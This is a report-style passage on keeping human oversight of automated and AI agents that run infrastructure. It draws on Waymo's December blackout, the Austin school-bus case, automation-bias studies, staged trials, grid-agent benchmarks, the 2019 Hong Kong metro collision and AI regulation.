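Experts initially told Axios, in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), that the blackout had probably cut the cars off from their remote assistants by disrupting phone service. Waymo's later account suggests instead that the assistants couldn't answer requests fast enough, and rough arithmetic makes that plausible. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If each answer takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. If all 829 cars in the blackout had sent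 one request at once, the last would have waited about 6 minutes, even with no requests from other cities.

Waymo reports that the connection takes only 150 to 250 milliseconds each way. In December, the queue mattered far more than this delay, which lawmakers have paid much attention to.

*On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith's commentary for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, suggests that poor handling of the queue could have made the delays worse than the shortage alone would. Some of the robotaxis were also blocking each other, which is hard to fix if the company treats each car as independent. Suppose three cars stand in a line and the one at the front is last in the queue for answers. An assistant who takes requests in order will clear the two rear cars first, but neither can move until the front car does. By the time the front car gets its answer, the others may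 need new ones. Smith calls the queuing explanation speculation, but the photographs of robotaxis stuck behind robotaxis support the point that the cars are not independent.

Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure "entirely foreseeable," according to Smart Cities Dive (2025). He worries more about an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he argues that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle one, and that companies should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. This is reasonable because the number of requests in a disaster grows with the fleet, so a company's success with 100 cars is little evidence that it can manage 1,000.

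### What Waymo and the regulators changed

Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution during its early deployment and is now adjusting them to its current scale. It has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologized and described a new system for prioritizing problems, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority. Its representatives declined to give the ratio of remote assistants to operating cars.

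Marking a region is a clever change because one decision replaces hundreds of nearly identical ones. But a mistake also becomes more serious. If someone marks the wrong region, every car in it may become less hesitant at once.

The change addresses only dark signals. *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) reports gridlock involving Waymo cars during the city's Fourth of July celebrations. In November, cars that could not get through flooded streets caused traffic jams, and Waymo paused service again, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). Something other than a backlog may have caused these jams, but a blackout marker would not have prevented either one.

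California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April 2026 that require companies to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and to direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The rules also set training and licensing standards for remote staff and allow the DMV to limit a company's fleet size. The DMV had published a first draft in April 2025, so the rules are not purely a response to the blackout. According to Digital Policy Alert, the emergency provisions apply from July 1, 2026.

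The 30-second rule covers the hotline but doesn't by itself ensure that enough people are available to respond to the cars. A state bill, SB 1246, would set statewide standards for remote operators and local technicians. It was awaiting a vote in the Assembly in August (Conklin, 2026, *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*).

San Francisco had asked the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet, and to have companies test them with city agencies. The CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a September proposal, would instead settle questions such as permit exemptions and airport service. In August, the commission's staff had approved Waymo's expansion to more of California after asking for more information about rider safety during disruptions.

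### When the person gives the wrong answer

A human's quick answer can do more harm than a slow one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings about a Waymo car in Austin, Texas. On January 12, 2026, the empty car stopped for a school bus picking up children. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

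In the Austin case, the car had acted correctly before a human assistant's wrong answer reversed its decision. Waymo says its software can reject an assistant's advice, and other companies have given similar assurances. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites the Austin case as a reason to doubt them. This safeguard is weakest when it matters most, because a car asks for help when its software is unsure, and software that is unsure whether it sees a school bus is poorly equipped to recognize a wrong answer about it.

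One remedy is to let an answer that keeps a machine stopped take effect at once, but require a second assistant to confirm an answer that releases it near children. The second assistant would help much less if both saw the same poor camera image.

The Senate report also found that all seven companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars need human help. Without that rate, $\lambda$ in the capacity formula, outsiders can't judge whether a company has enough staff.

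### Attention, fatigue and skill

Experiments clearly show the automation bias that lawmakers raised in the dispute over SMART. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to point out, while students without it noticed 97%. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, its users followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it. Professionals would probably do better than students, but they spend years using aids that are nearly always right.

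Approval fatigue sets in when people see so many requests that they stop reading them. It is a familiar problem in hospitals, where prescribing software interrupts doctors with warnings about doses and drug interactions. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of such warnings. Many of the overrides were correct because many of the warnings were irrelevant, but seeing so many irrelevant warnings also gets doctors into the habit of dismissing warnings without reading them.

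Rare errors are harder to spot, even for someone who is trying to find them. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. So if an agent improves from one bad proposal in ten to one in 100, the person checking its proposals may catch a smaller share of the bad ones.

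Loss of skill is mainly a problem when a human has to take over from an agent. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014. Their ability to fly by hand had held up fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without the map display and recognizing failed instruments. Those are the skills a control-room operator would need most after an agent fails.

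Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four clinics in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop, but if even half of the drop is due to lost skill, doctors lost that skill within months.

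These studies took place in laboratories, simulators and hospitals. Their percentages should not be used unadjusted in a safety calculation for a grid or a railway, where operators have different training and work in teams. The direction of the effects is more likely to apply there than their size.

### Working with AI in control rooms

Mussi and colleagues describe ways of dividing work between operators and AI in which operators do more than approve proposals. They report that grid engineers today mostly explore solutions by hand and test them in simulations, with little automated advice. An AI assistant could suggest remedies for an overloaded line and learn from the engineer's response.

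Railways are considering two ways of using AI to reschedule trains. In one, the AI detects a disruption, reschedules the trains and carries out the new plan, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority. In the other, people and the AI work on the schedule together. The AI may propose alternatives for the dispatcher to check, or it may check the dispatcher's plan.

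If the dispatcher makes the plan and the AI checks it, the dispatcher keeps practicing the whole job. This is slower than letting the AI propose first, and it misses better plans the AI would have found unprompted. A railway could use this method on some shifts and let the AI propose first on others.

In air traffic control, supervisors decide when to split a busy sector between two controllers or merge two quiet sectors, without an integrated tool to help them. The AI system that Mussi and colleagues describe would predict when a change is necessary and either recommend it or carry it out. Recommending changes looks like the better starting point, since a person usually has enough time to decide and the decision depends partly on which controllers are available.

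The article sets out requirements and research directions but does not test these arrangements. It argues that AI systems should keep operators engaged and preserve their skills, and concedes that real examples of people and AI learning from each other remain limited.

### Which actions should need approval

It can be reasonable to require a person to approve every action. People know things that no sensor records, such as that a crew is working in a trench or that a manager has doubts about a new transformer. They may also catch an error that the agent and its gate share, if they have other sources of information. When an agent acts only a few times a day, approving every action takes little work.

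The case for having an operator approve every action weakens as the number of actions grows. Suppose an agent makes 200 proposals in a shift, and two are wrong. An operator who misses 30% of rare errors, as Wolfe's volunteers did, would approve an average of 0.6 wrong actions per shift. If a filter sends the operator only the 20 most doubtful proposals, including both wrong ones, one in ten of those is wrong. Wolfe's volunteers missed 16% of errors at that rate, which would reduce the average to about 0.3. The operator would also have ten times as long to check each proposal.

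But any wrong proposal that the filter classes as routine goes through unreviewed. With these numbers, the filter has to send the operator at least five of every six wrong proposals to catch as many errors as having the operator review everything. A utility can check whether it does by sending the operator a random sample of the routine proposals. It can also add deliberately wrong proposals that never reach the equipment, as airports do with fake weapons in baggage X-rays. This lets the utility measure how many errors the operator misses, and it makes errors less rare among the proposals the operator sees.

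Most large fleets and busy networks should require fewer approvals. A person should approve actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or close to a limit, if there is time. Rate limits, gates and protection systems have to contain errors in all other actions, and in any that happen too fast for a person to review.

Each approval request also needs a rule for when nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited, sometimes in the middle of an intersection. Smith wants the industry's technical standard to set minimum requirements for a safe stopping condition, and argues that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, may not qualify as highly automated. On a power grid, an unanswered proposal should normally lapse, and the protection system should stay in place in case the problem gets worse.

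When answers slow down, the operator can also reduce the number of machines that need them. In the example with 500 vehicles and 30 assistants, a tenfold rise in requests leaves enough staff for only 60 vehicles. The company would have to start parking the other 440 as soon as the queue grows, while they can still reach the curb without help.

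## Simulation, trial runs and staged introduction

An operator has to know roughly how often an agent is wrong to decide which of its actions need a person's approval. A simulator can help measure this without damaging the real network, but no simulator reproduces everything that happens there. It is safer to introduce the agent in stages and extend its authority only as the evidence builds up.

### From replay to wider use

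*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length tutorial, recommends such a sequence for controllers that learn by trial and error. The sequence starts with unfamiliar scenarios, simulator stress tests and replay, then moves to shadow mode and a small live trial. Engineers put the controller into full use only after they have tested the monitoring and the rollback to the old controller. For an AI agent on a physical network, it makes sense to add tests with real hardware and a period in advisory mode. The conditions in the table are suggestions, not an established standard.

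| Stage | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of past data | The agent has handled a full year, including the worst days, and engineers can explain each serious disagreement with the operators | It proposes a command that would have broken a limit |
| Simulation with injected faults | It stays safe through dead sensors, false readings, lost connections and failed equipment, including two faults at once | A new type of unsafe command appears, or the simulator stops matching the real network |
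| Real hardware connected to a simulator | Commands arrive on time with the right values, and the limits, expiry and stop all work | A command reaches the wrong device or arrives in the wrong units |
| Shadow mode | Its error rate on live data stays below a figure set beforehand, through each season | Live data cause errors that the simulator did not |
| Advisory mode | Results are at least as good as before, and operators catch deliberately wrong recommendations | Operators start accepting recommendations without checking them |
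| One zone | The zone does as well as similar zones, and staff have taken over by hand in a drill | A protection system has to stop something the agent did, or the fallback fails |
| Wider use, a few zones at a time | Each enlargement runs without trouble for a fixed period | Zones disturb one another, or someone changes the model, prompt or tools |

Replay takes little effort, but the data cover only what followed the operators' own decisions. If they opened one line on a hot afternoon and the agent would have opened another, engineers have to simulate what would have happened next. Emergencies are also rare in past data. If one decision in 1,000 involves an emergency, a replay of 10,000 decisions includes about ten emergencies, while a simulator can generate thousands.

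In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect a real device, such as a protective relay or a traffic-signal controller, to a simulator that runs in real time. The simulator sends the device the signals it would receive in the field and feeds the device's responses back into the simulation. The test can expose unit errors, such as a setpoint that the agent sends in kilowatts and the device reads as megawatts. Much research on LLM grid agents stops short of this stage, and Xia lists such tests with solar inverters as a next step.

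Shadow mode adds live data, with its gaps, delays and odd values. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compared shadow runs with isolated sandbox tests on upgrades to embodied agents, which are AI systems that control a body such as a robot's. In each round, shadow runs exposed an average of 17 departures from policy and 8 cases of unstable retrying that the sandbox had missed. Those numbers won't carry over to a power grid, but live timing could cause unexpected behavior there too.

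Shadow mode doesn't test how an agent's errors build up, because the agent's commands are never carried out. Suppose they would have let a water tank run low by 6 p.m. The operators kept the real tank full, so the agent's next command starts from a full tank instead of the low one it would have caused. Judging the commands is also a lot of work. An agent that issues a command every five minutes and agrees with the operators 97% of the time still disagrees with them about nine times a day, and somebody has to work out who was right each time.

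Advisory mode tests the people as well as the agent, but only if someone records the rejected recommendations and bad outcomes, which the FAA's figures for SMART left out. The first live zone after advisory mode should be an ordinary one with good manual backup, because success in the easiest zone is weak evidence about the others. A trial in one zone also can't show whether agents in several zones will overreact together.

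Before each stage begins, an operator should write down the conditions for moving to the next stage and for returning to an earlier one, because once a project is late, almost any bad result can look like an exception. A new model also has to repeat the earlier stages, because models react differently to the same setup. *FLARE* (2026) tested five small models on restoring power to a local grid. Removing the agent's memory barely affected four of them but made the decisions of the smallest, Qwen 3B, much worse.

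### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent issues an unsafe command in a share $p$ of cases. The chance that it completes $n$ independent trials without one is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an agent completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. With no failures in 300 trials, the bound is 1%. A bound of one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. An agent that acts every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, so a failure rate of one in 100,000 would mean roughly one unsafe command a year. Collecting 300,000 decisions in shadow mode would take that agent almost three years.

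A single failure raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so the same assurance takes about 470,000 trials. Engineers will usually want to fix the fault and keep adding to the same trial count, but the fix changes the agent, so the earlier trials are only indirect evidence about the repaired version.

In a simulator, running enough trials is no longer much of an obstacle. Xia's 1,500 test runs with three Claude models cost $61. At the rate Xia paid for the most expensive, Opus 5.5, 300,000 runs would cost about $22,500. It is harder to make the trials independent and representative of real use. Twelve decisions in the same hour are made under nearly the same grid conditions, so they provide much less evidence than twelve from different days. And if one decision in 1,000 involves an emergency, 300,000 decisions from normal use would include only about 300 emergencies. Even if the agent made no errors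 in those 300, its failure rate in emergencies, when an error is likely to do the most harm, could still be 1%.

In *AgentiGrid* (2026), an agent that sets up and runs grid simulations issued the correct commands in all 120 sessions with four LLMs. The rule gives an upper bound of 2.5% on the error rate, but only for sessions like these, and *AgentiGrid* calls the task relatively simple. If each LLM ran 30 of the sessions, the bound for any one LLM is about 10%.

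### What the simulators leave out

Grid2Op, which originated at the French grid operator RTE, is the best-known simulator for learning agents on power grids. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, it models AC power flows, line limits, generator constraints and random changes in load. It calculates the state the grid settles into at each time step, and the steps are typically five minutes apart, so it leaves out the oscillations and fast voltage changes that mattered in the Iberian blackout. By default, it also gives the agent complete and correct data.

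Agents have become very good at running simulated power grids. *Learning to Run Power Networks* (2026) uses a planning method modeled on the game-playing program AlphaZero to keep a 14-bus grid running for up to 98.43% of a four-week test, and describes that benchmark as effectively solved. But a score below 100% means at least one run ended early, which on a real grid would be a blackout.

Completing a simulated run without a blackout is also a lenient measure of safety, because Grid2Op lets lines run above their ratings for a while. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) trained simple controllers to imitate a more complex one, and they completed 59 of 100 three-week runs, compared with 37 for the original. According to the study, a controller with a high score can still have locally unsafe moments. An operator should therefore count overloads separately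 from blackouts.

Researchers often simulate road traffic with SUMO, an open-source program from the German Aerospace Center that models each vehicle individually. Its standard driver model keeps a safe distance, so SUMO is a poor tool for estimating crashes. By default, SUMO also removes a car that has been stuck for five minutes and puts it back farther along its route. This keeps the simulation from stalling, but it can hide the gridlock that a bad signal plan causes. Anyone testing an agent should turn this feature off or count the removals.

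Railways have a similar gap between research tools and engineering tools. Flatland, which Swiss Federal Railways helped create for AI competitions, puts trains on a grid where each cell can hold one train. It is useful for studying how to reschedule hundreds of trains after a breakdown, but in the competition version trains need no braking distance. Engineering simulators such as OpenTrack calculate acceleration and braking. They normally simulate signaling that works as designed, so testing a fault in the signaling software requires running the actual software.

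### How language-model agents perform

Two related benchmarks test LLM agents on the studies that grid engineers carry out. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a 39-bus grid and 1,035 possible double outages. An agent could check 80 of them and had to report the 20 worst. A hidden program recalculated everything, so an agent got no credit for a persuasive report unless it had run the checks. The table gives the share of the 20 worst outages that each method found and properly reported, averaged over eight versions of the grid.

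| Method | Share of the 20 worst outages |
|---|---|
| Check the pairs of lines that normally carry the most power | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30% |
| Mix of three simple screening methods | 23% |
| Qwen3.5 | 8% |
| Random choice | 8% |
| Command-R 35B | 2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 1% |

The winning screen was one of the agents' tools. GPT-5.5 could have scored 52% by checking the first 80 pairs on its list. Command-R had found 13% of the worst outages, but it usually failed to submit a report. None of the LLMs used the tool for reducing overloads. These models are behind the best of late 2026, but the comparison is still a good reason to test any agent against the simplest method that could do its job. The benchmark uses DC power flow, so it leaves out voltage. It also never gives the agent false data, as Xia notes.

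*PowerAgentBench-Dyn* (Zhang, Pomarico and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents using dynamic simulations. In one task, the agent had to repair a model of a solar plant whose controls were so aggressive that it failed all eight tests. The agent could change only four settings and had five attempts. Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in all ten of their runs, and Haiku 4.5 in nine. In another task, the agent had to pick the three most dangerous of ten short circuits, simulate them and evaluate remedies. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed all ten runs, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 completed nine, and Haiku completed seven. Most failures by the weaker models came from trouble operating the simulation software.

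The strong models did well, but ten runs without a failure only give a 95% upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. With one failure in ten, the bound is 39%, so these runs are too few to show that Opus is more reliable than Haiku at repairing the model. All ten runs also repeated the same case, so they measure how consistent an agent is on that case, not how it would handle a new one.

Tasks get harder as the grid grows. The agent that Rojas and colleagues tested on lost equipment repaired 8 of 13 cases on a 14-bus grid, 6 of 13 on 30 buses and 3 of 13 on 57, partly because it ran out of permitted steps. Real transmission grids can have thousands of buses. *PowerBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in data analysis, where leading models did reasonably well on one device but struggled across several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the right evidence.

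Simulation can reveal errors that would be obvious to any householder. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tested agents that managed simulated home devices through a power outage. One agent turned off the refrigerator as a non-critical load, and another kept applying its outage rules after the power returned. Tests should therefore continue through the recovery.

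Tests of an agent can also be wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) covers 41 types of engineering task, from relay settings to restoring service, and the strongest agents scored close to the maximum. About half of its checks are exact for the problem as set, the others use simplified models, and none runs a full grid simulator. When every agent failed a task, Trashchenkov took this as a sign that the task or its check might be faulty, and found a bug that way. The benchmark also generates fresh cases from a secret number, so that no agent can have seen the answers in training. A utility could generate the scenarios it uses to judge a vendor's agent in the same way.

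The US Department of Energy offers a more flexible test. In July, its cybersecurity and emergency office, CESER (2026), released a testbed called Stormbreaker with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. It extends Mjölnir, a testbed for AI in the energy sector that CESER launched in April. With Stormbreaker, engineers can change one part of an agent at a time, such as its prompt or tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the agent fails, which should help them decide where to limit its authority. The announcement gives no results for any agent.

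### The 2019 collision in Hong Kong

In early 2019, the Hong Kong metro operator MTR was preparing a new signaling system for its Tsuen Wan Line. The contractor had spent more than two years testing it on the track outside service hours, and MTR had run eight drills since mid-February without trouble. The ninth drill, on March 18, involved 34 trains. It did not involve AI. At 2:44 a.m., a train entering Central station at 19 km/h hit another that was leaving at 31 km/h. Both drivers were taken to the hospital and discharged the same day.

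EMSD's *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), from the government department that oversees railway safety, explains the cause. Three computers could control that part of the line. The first two held the same data, and the third took over if both failed. To keep bad data from disabling all three, the designers did not copy all the data to the third. When it took control, it was supposed to rebuild the missing data, including the list of conflict zones, where tracks meet and only one train may enter at a time.

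A programming error kept it from rebuilding that list. In the third computer's data, the crossover at Central was not a conflict zone, so the train protection let both trains in. The error dated from July 2017. According to a document from Hong Kong's legislature, LegCo, the contractor introduced it while correcting a mismatch between the software and the original design, which it had discovered a month earlier.

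The drill simulated a failure of the first two computers during rush hour, to give staff practice with the third. The old signaling system was switched off, so the software under test was the trains' only automatic protection. One driver pressed the emergency stop, but too late. If a test has to disable the independent protection, staff need another way to keep trains apart, such as letting only one train at a time near each crossover.

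Investigators later ran the same software in simulators at three sites and reproduced the collision. Neither the factory tests nor the track tests had fully covered conflicting routes after a switch to the third computer. By the formula, eight clean drills would give an upper bound of 31% on the chance of failure per drill. Even that bound is too low, because EMSD's list describes only the ninth drill as practice for a failure of these computers, and the other eight covered other situations.

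An independent safety assessor also warned MTR in October 2018 that weaknesses in the safety process could lead to an accident. In February and March 2019, the assessor called the likelihood of an accident unacceptably high. MTR postponed the opening by six months but continued the drills. The assessor's job was to certify the system for passengers, not to decide whether it was ready for tests with trains. One group of experts hired by EMSD found that people had misread a slide presentation as permission for the drills, and blamed schedule and commercial pressure. Another expert, Roderick Smith, pointed out that nobody had clearly told MTR to stop testing.

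MTR agreed to have the assessor also cover track tests, and to simulate more situations. EMSD (2019) added that MTR should avoid relying too much on the contractor. For an AI agent, this means someone other than the vendor should decide whether it is ready for each live stage, including the trials.

### The ground stop and the patching outages of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, the FAA stopped departures across the United States at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time (3:54 according to Ryan) and resumed them at 8:15. It was the first nationwide stop since January 2023, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026).

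*FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (Halldale, 2026) describes a flood of data on the FAA's telecommunications network, with about 1,000 connection attempts every 4 to 5 seconds. This destabilized old equipment and disrupted radar feeds and radio at 17 of the 22 en route centers. The excess traffic came from a radar site in Texas and a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, where the network contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router. The network stabilized when L3Harris blocked both sites. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and all landed safely. Airlines and other operators canceled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the stop.

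The new router is an obvious possible cause, but the FAA and L3Harris were still investigating the root cause when the statement appeared. The FAA had found no sign of a cyberattack and said that SMART was not involved. If the router was the cause, the ground stop shows a weakness in starting with one zone. Installing equipment at a single site limits the damage only if something at the edge of the site keeps trouble from spreading. The FAA has since turned off the broadcast function on the routers where the problem began and on about 60 similar ones.

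Other outages that month had a clearer link to AI. Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had failures in the following week, as did an internal communications system at the National Security Agency. According to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the banking and NSA outages to botched patches. AI models had been finding security flaws faster than staff could safely repair them. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work on top of 3,000 employees. Warner's office did not link the ground stop to botched patches.

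Urgent patches are hard to introduce in stages because delay has its own risk. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff can't always test every update fully, since attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime. His point holds for a bank's website, but on equipment that controls a physical network, an operator can often turn off the vulnerable function or cut its outside connection while engineers test the patch. This is inconvenient for a few days, but the operator doesn't have to choose between an untested change and an open flaw. If the function is essential, the operator can patch one site first, provided that a failure there can't make other sites fail.

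### Cases that nobody tested

David Dalrymple, who directs a £59 million program on AI safety guarantees at Britain's research agency ARIA, argues that testing can never be enough for systems like these. *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heat wave just as clouds reduce solar output. An agent that passed tests on each problem separately could still fail when both occur together. Dalrymple adds that fixing test failures one by one can create new ones, as the correction in Hong Kong did.

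Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent make over a billion combinations, before counting how severe each one is or when it starts. Dalrymple also notes that standards for nuclear plants often require the chance of dangerous failure to be below one in 10,000 per year. Showing that plants meet this standard through operation alone would take 30,000 plant-years without a dangerous failure.

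But the collision in Hong Kong took only the failure of two computers, which was the purpose of the drill, and two trains at one crossover. A simulator could have reproduced it, but nobody had run the case. Although it is impossible to test everything, tests should include the situations that a safety feature exists to handle.

Runtime limits, such as gates and rate limits, cover part of what remains, because they don't depend on anyone having foreseen the situation. They also reduce the amount of testing. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that an agent issues an unsafe command at most once in 1,000 cases, and 300 unsafe test commands show that the gate misses at most one in 100. If their errors are unrelated, the combined bound is one in 100,000 after 3,300 trials instead of 300,000. (Each bound has its own 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure deserves somewhat less confidence.)

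The multiplication fails if the agent and gate rely on the same false data. Engineers therefore need to test the two together with false data, as Xia did, before they claim the combined protection of both.

Dalrymple's own proposal goes further than runtime limits. An AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that its actions stay within safe bounds, a separate program would check the proof, and monitors would track whether the real network still matched the proof's assumptions. This is promising for limits that engineers can specify precisely, though when Dalrymple described it in 2025, researchers were still developing the mathematical languages it needs. Its usefulness also depends largely on which properties engineers choose to prove. In Hong Kong, requiring a proof that two trains could never enter the same crossover would have exposed the error. Proving only that the software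 matched its design documents might have missed it, because the documents did not mention that the third computer had to rebuild the conflict zones.

Gates and rate limits also can't send a command that the agent has missed. If an agent does nothing while the voltage rises, every command it has issued may be within its limits. An operator has to test for missing actions as well as wrong ones, and keep an alarm or an automatic scheme that responds to the voltage itself.

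## Laws, standards, records and incident reports

Few rules deal specifically with AI that controls infrastructure, so an operator who skips the trial stages or leaves out the gate usually breaks no rule about AI. The safety rules for the network itself still apply, and some are strict. The table shows which of the main rules are binding in December 2026.

| Rule | Who it applies to | Force |
|---|---|---|
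| Joint guidance on AI in operational technology | Owners and operators of critical infrastructure | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Companies that supply or use AI safety components in certain networks | Binding, but not until December 2, 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Anyone who uses AI to control critical infrastructure in the state | Binding since 2025 |
| NERC reliability standards | Companies that run the North American high-voltage grid | Binding, but not written for AI |
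| Functional-safety standards | Makers and users of protection systems | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires them |
| New York's order on utility AI | Gas, water and electric utilities in the state | Binding, but only a duty to report |

### The joint guidance of December 2025

The most detailed advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American agency CISA wrote with Australia's cybersecurity center and seven other agencies from the United States, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, to consider whether AI suits the job, to set up governance and testing, and to build in oversight and fail-safes. Under the second, an operator should first ask whether an established technology would be enough.

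The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. A safety threshold or a reading from another sensor should bring in a person if an AI system changes control logic. Staff should also practice checking the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses, which is how the compliance officer in Sandy discovered the running pump.

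As a fail-safe, every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should decide beforehand how poor the AI's performance has to be to trigger the switch, and their emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

The agencies prefer a "push-based" design to keep AI separate from control networks. The control network sends data out to the AI system, ideally over a one-way link, and the AI has no standing connection back in. An attacker who takes over the AI then gains no route to the equipment. This works well for a forecasting tool, but an agent that issues commands needs a connection back in. The agencies say little about how to build one, except that new connections should go through the operator's existing controlled entry points. A gate that holds the only credentials for the equipment, as in Rafy's design, would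 be a reasonable addition.

Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so an operator can acquire it without choosing to. The agencies recommend contracts that require vendors to disclose AI features, warn customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator turn the features off.

The guidance is least helpful for agents with real authority. Both of its worked examples are about predicting when equipment will need maintenance, and in one of them the AI can only read data. The agencies want "sufficient testing" before an AI system goes live, but don't say how much is sufficient. They also acknowledge that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT.

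### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. The AI system's supplier must design it so that people can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The system must also log events automatically. A utility that uses the system must assign trained people with the authority to oversee it, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system appears dangerous.

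If a serious incident occurs, the utility must tell the supplier immediately, and the supplier must report it to national authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about it. The deadline is 10 days if someone has died and two days for a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law came into force six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, the group that includes infrastructure, as December 2, 2027. For AI safety components in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as elevators, Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives August 2, 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital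 Omnibus for AI approved* explains that one purpose of the delay was to have technical standards ready before companies must comply. That is a fair reason, since a duty to provide "human oversight" is hard to meet or enforce until someone specifies what it involves. But the delay also gives utilities 16 more months to install agents before the duties apply.

Some of those agents may never be subject to the duties. The Act exempts most systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities get a later deadline instead. Regulators will have to decide whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant change. It should, because the new model may respond differently to the same data.

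It is also unclear which agents are "safety components". The Act's introductory text describes these as systems that protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function, and gives the monitoring of water pressure as an example. An agent that schedules the pumps hardly fits this description, since the water supply depends on it and it does not provide the protection. Yet the Act's formal definition also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover the pump agent. If regulators read the term narrowly, the Act will apply to AI in protection systems, where the joint guidance advises against LLMs anyway, but not to agents that issue ordinary commands.

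The reporting duty has a similar weakness. Operators can end most blackouts within a day, so a supplier could argue that even a large one was not "irreversible". Deaths or serious damage to property would still require a report, but near misses don't count. If an AI system erased speed restrictions as the Cambrian signaling computer did, and again nobody was hurt, the supplier would probably have nothing to report under the Act. Railways and aviation mostly fall outside these duties because the EU regulates them under separate safety laws.

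### Montana's one-paragraph duty

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits government, which may restrict private use of computing only for a compelling reason. One paragraph requires whoever deploys an AI system that controls critical infrastructure "in whole or in part" to write a reasonable risk management policy. The policy must consider a recognized framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan written under federal requirements also satisfies the law. Critical infrastructure includes substations, water treatment plants, gas regulation stations and railroad tracks, according to Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions*.

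The law requires the policy only after deployment. It does not require the deployer to file the policy with anyone or test it, and it sets no penalty for failing to write one. It covers only AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which it does not define. It also excludes technology that gives users information or recommendations in natural language, if a usage policy bans unlawful content. An LLM that advises a control room would therefore probably be exempt, and the vendor of an agent that issues commands might claim the same exemption.

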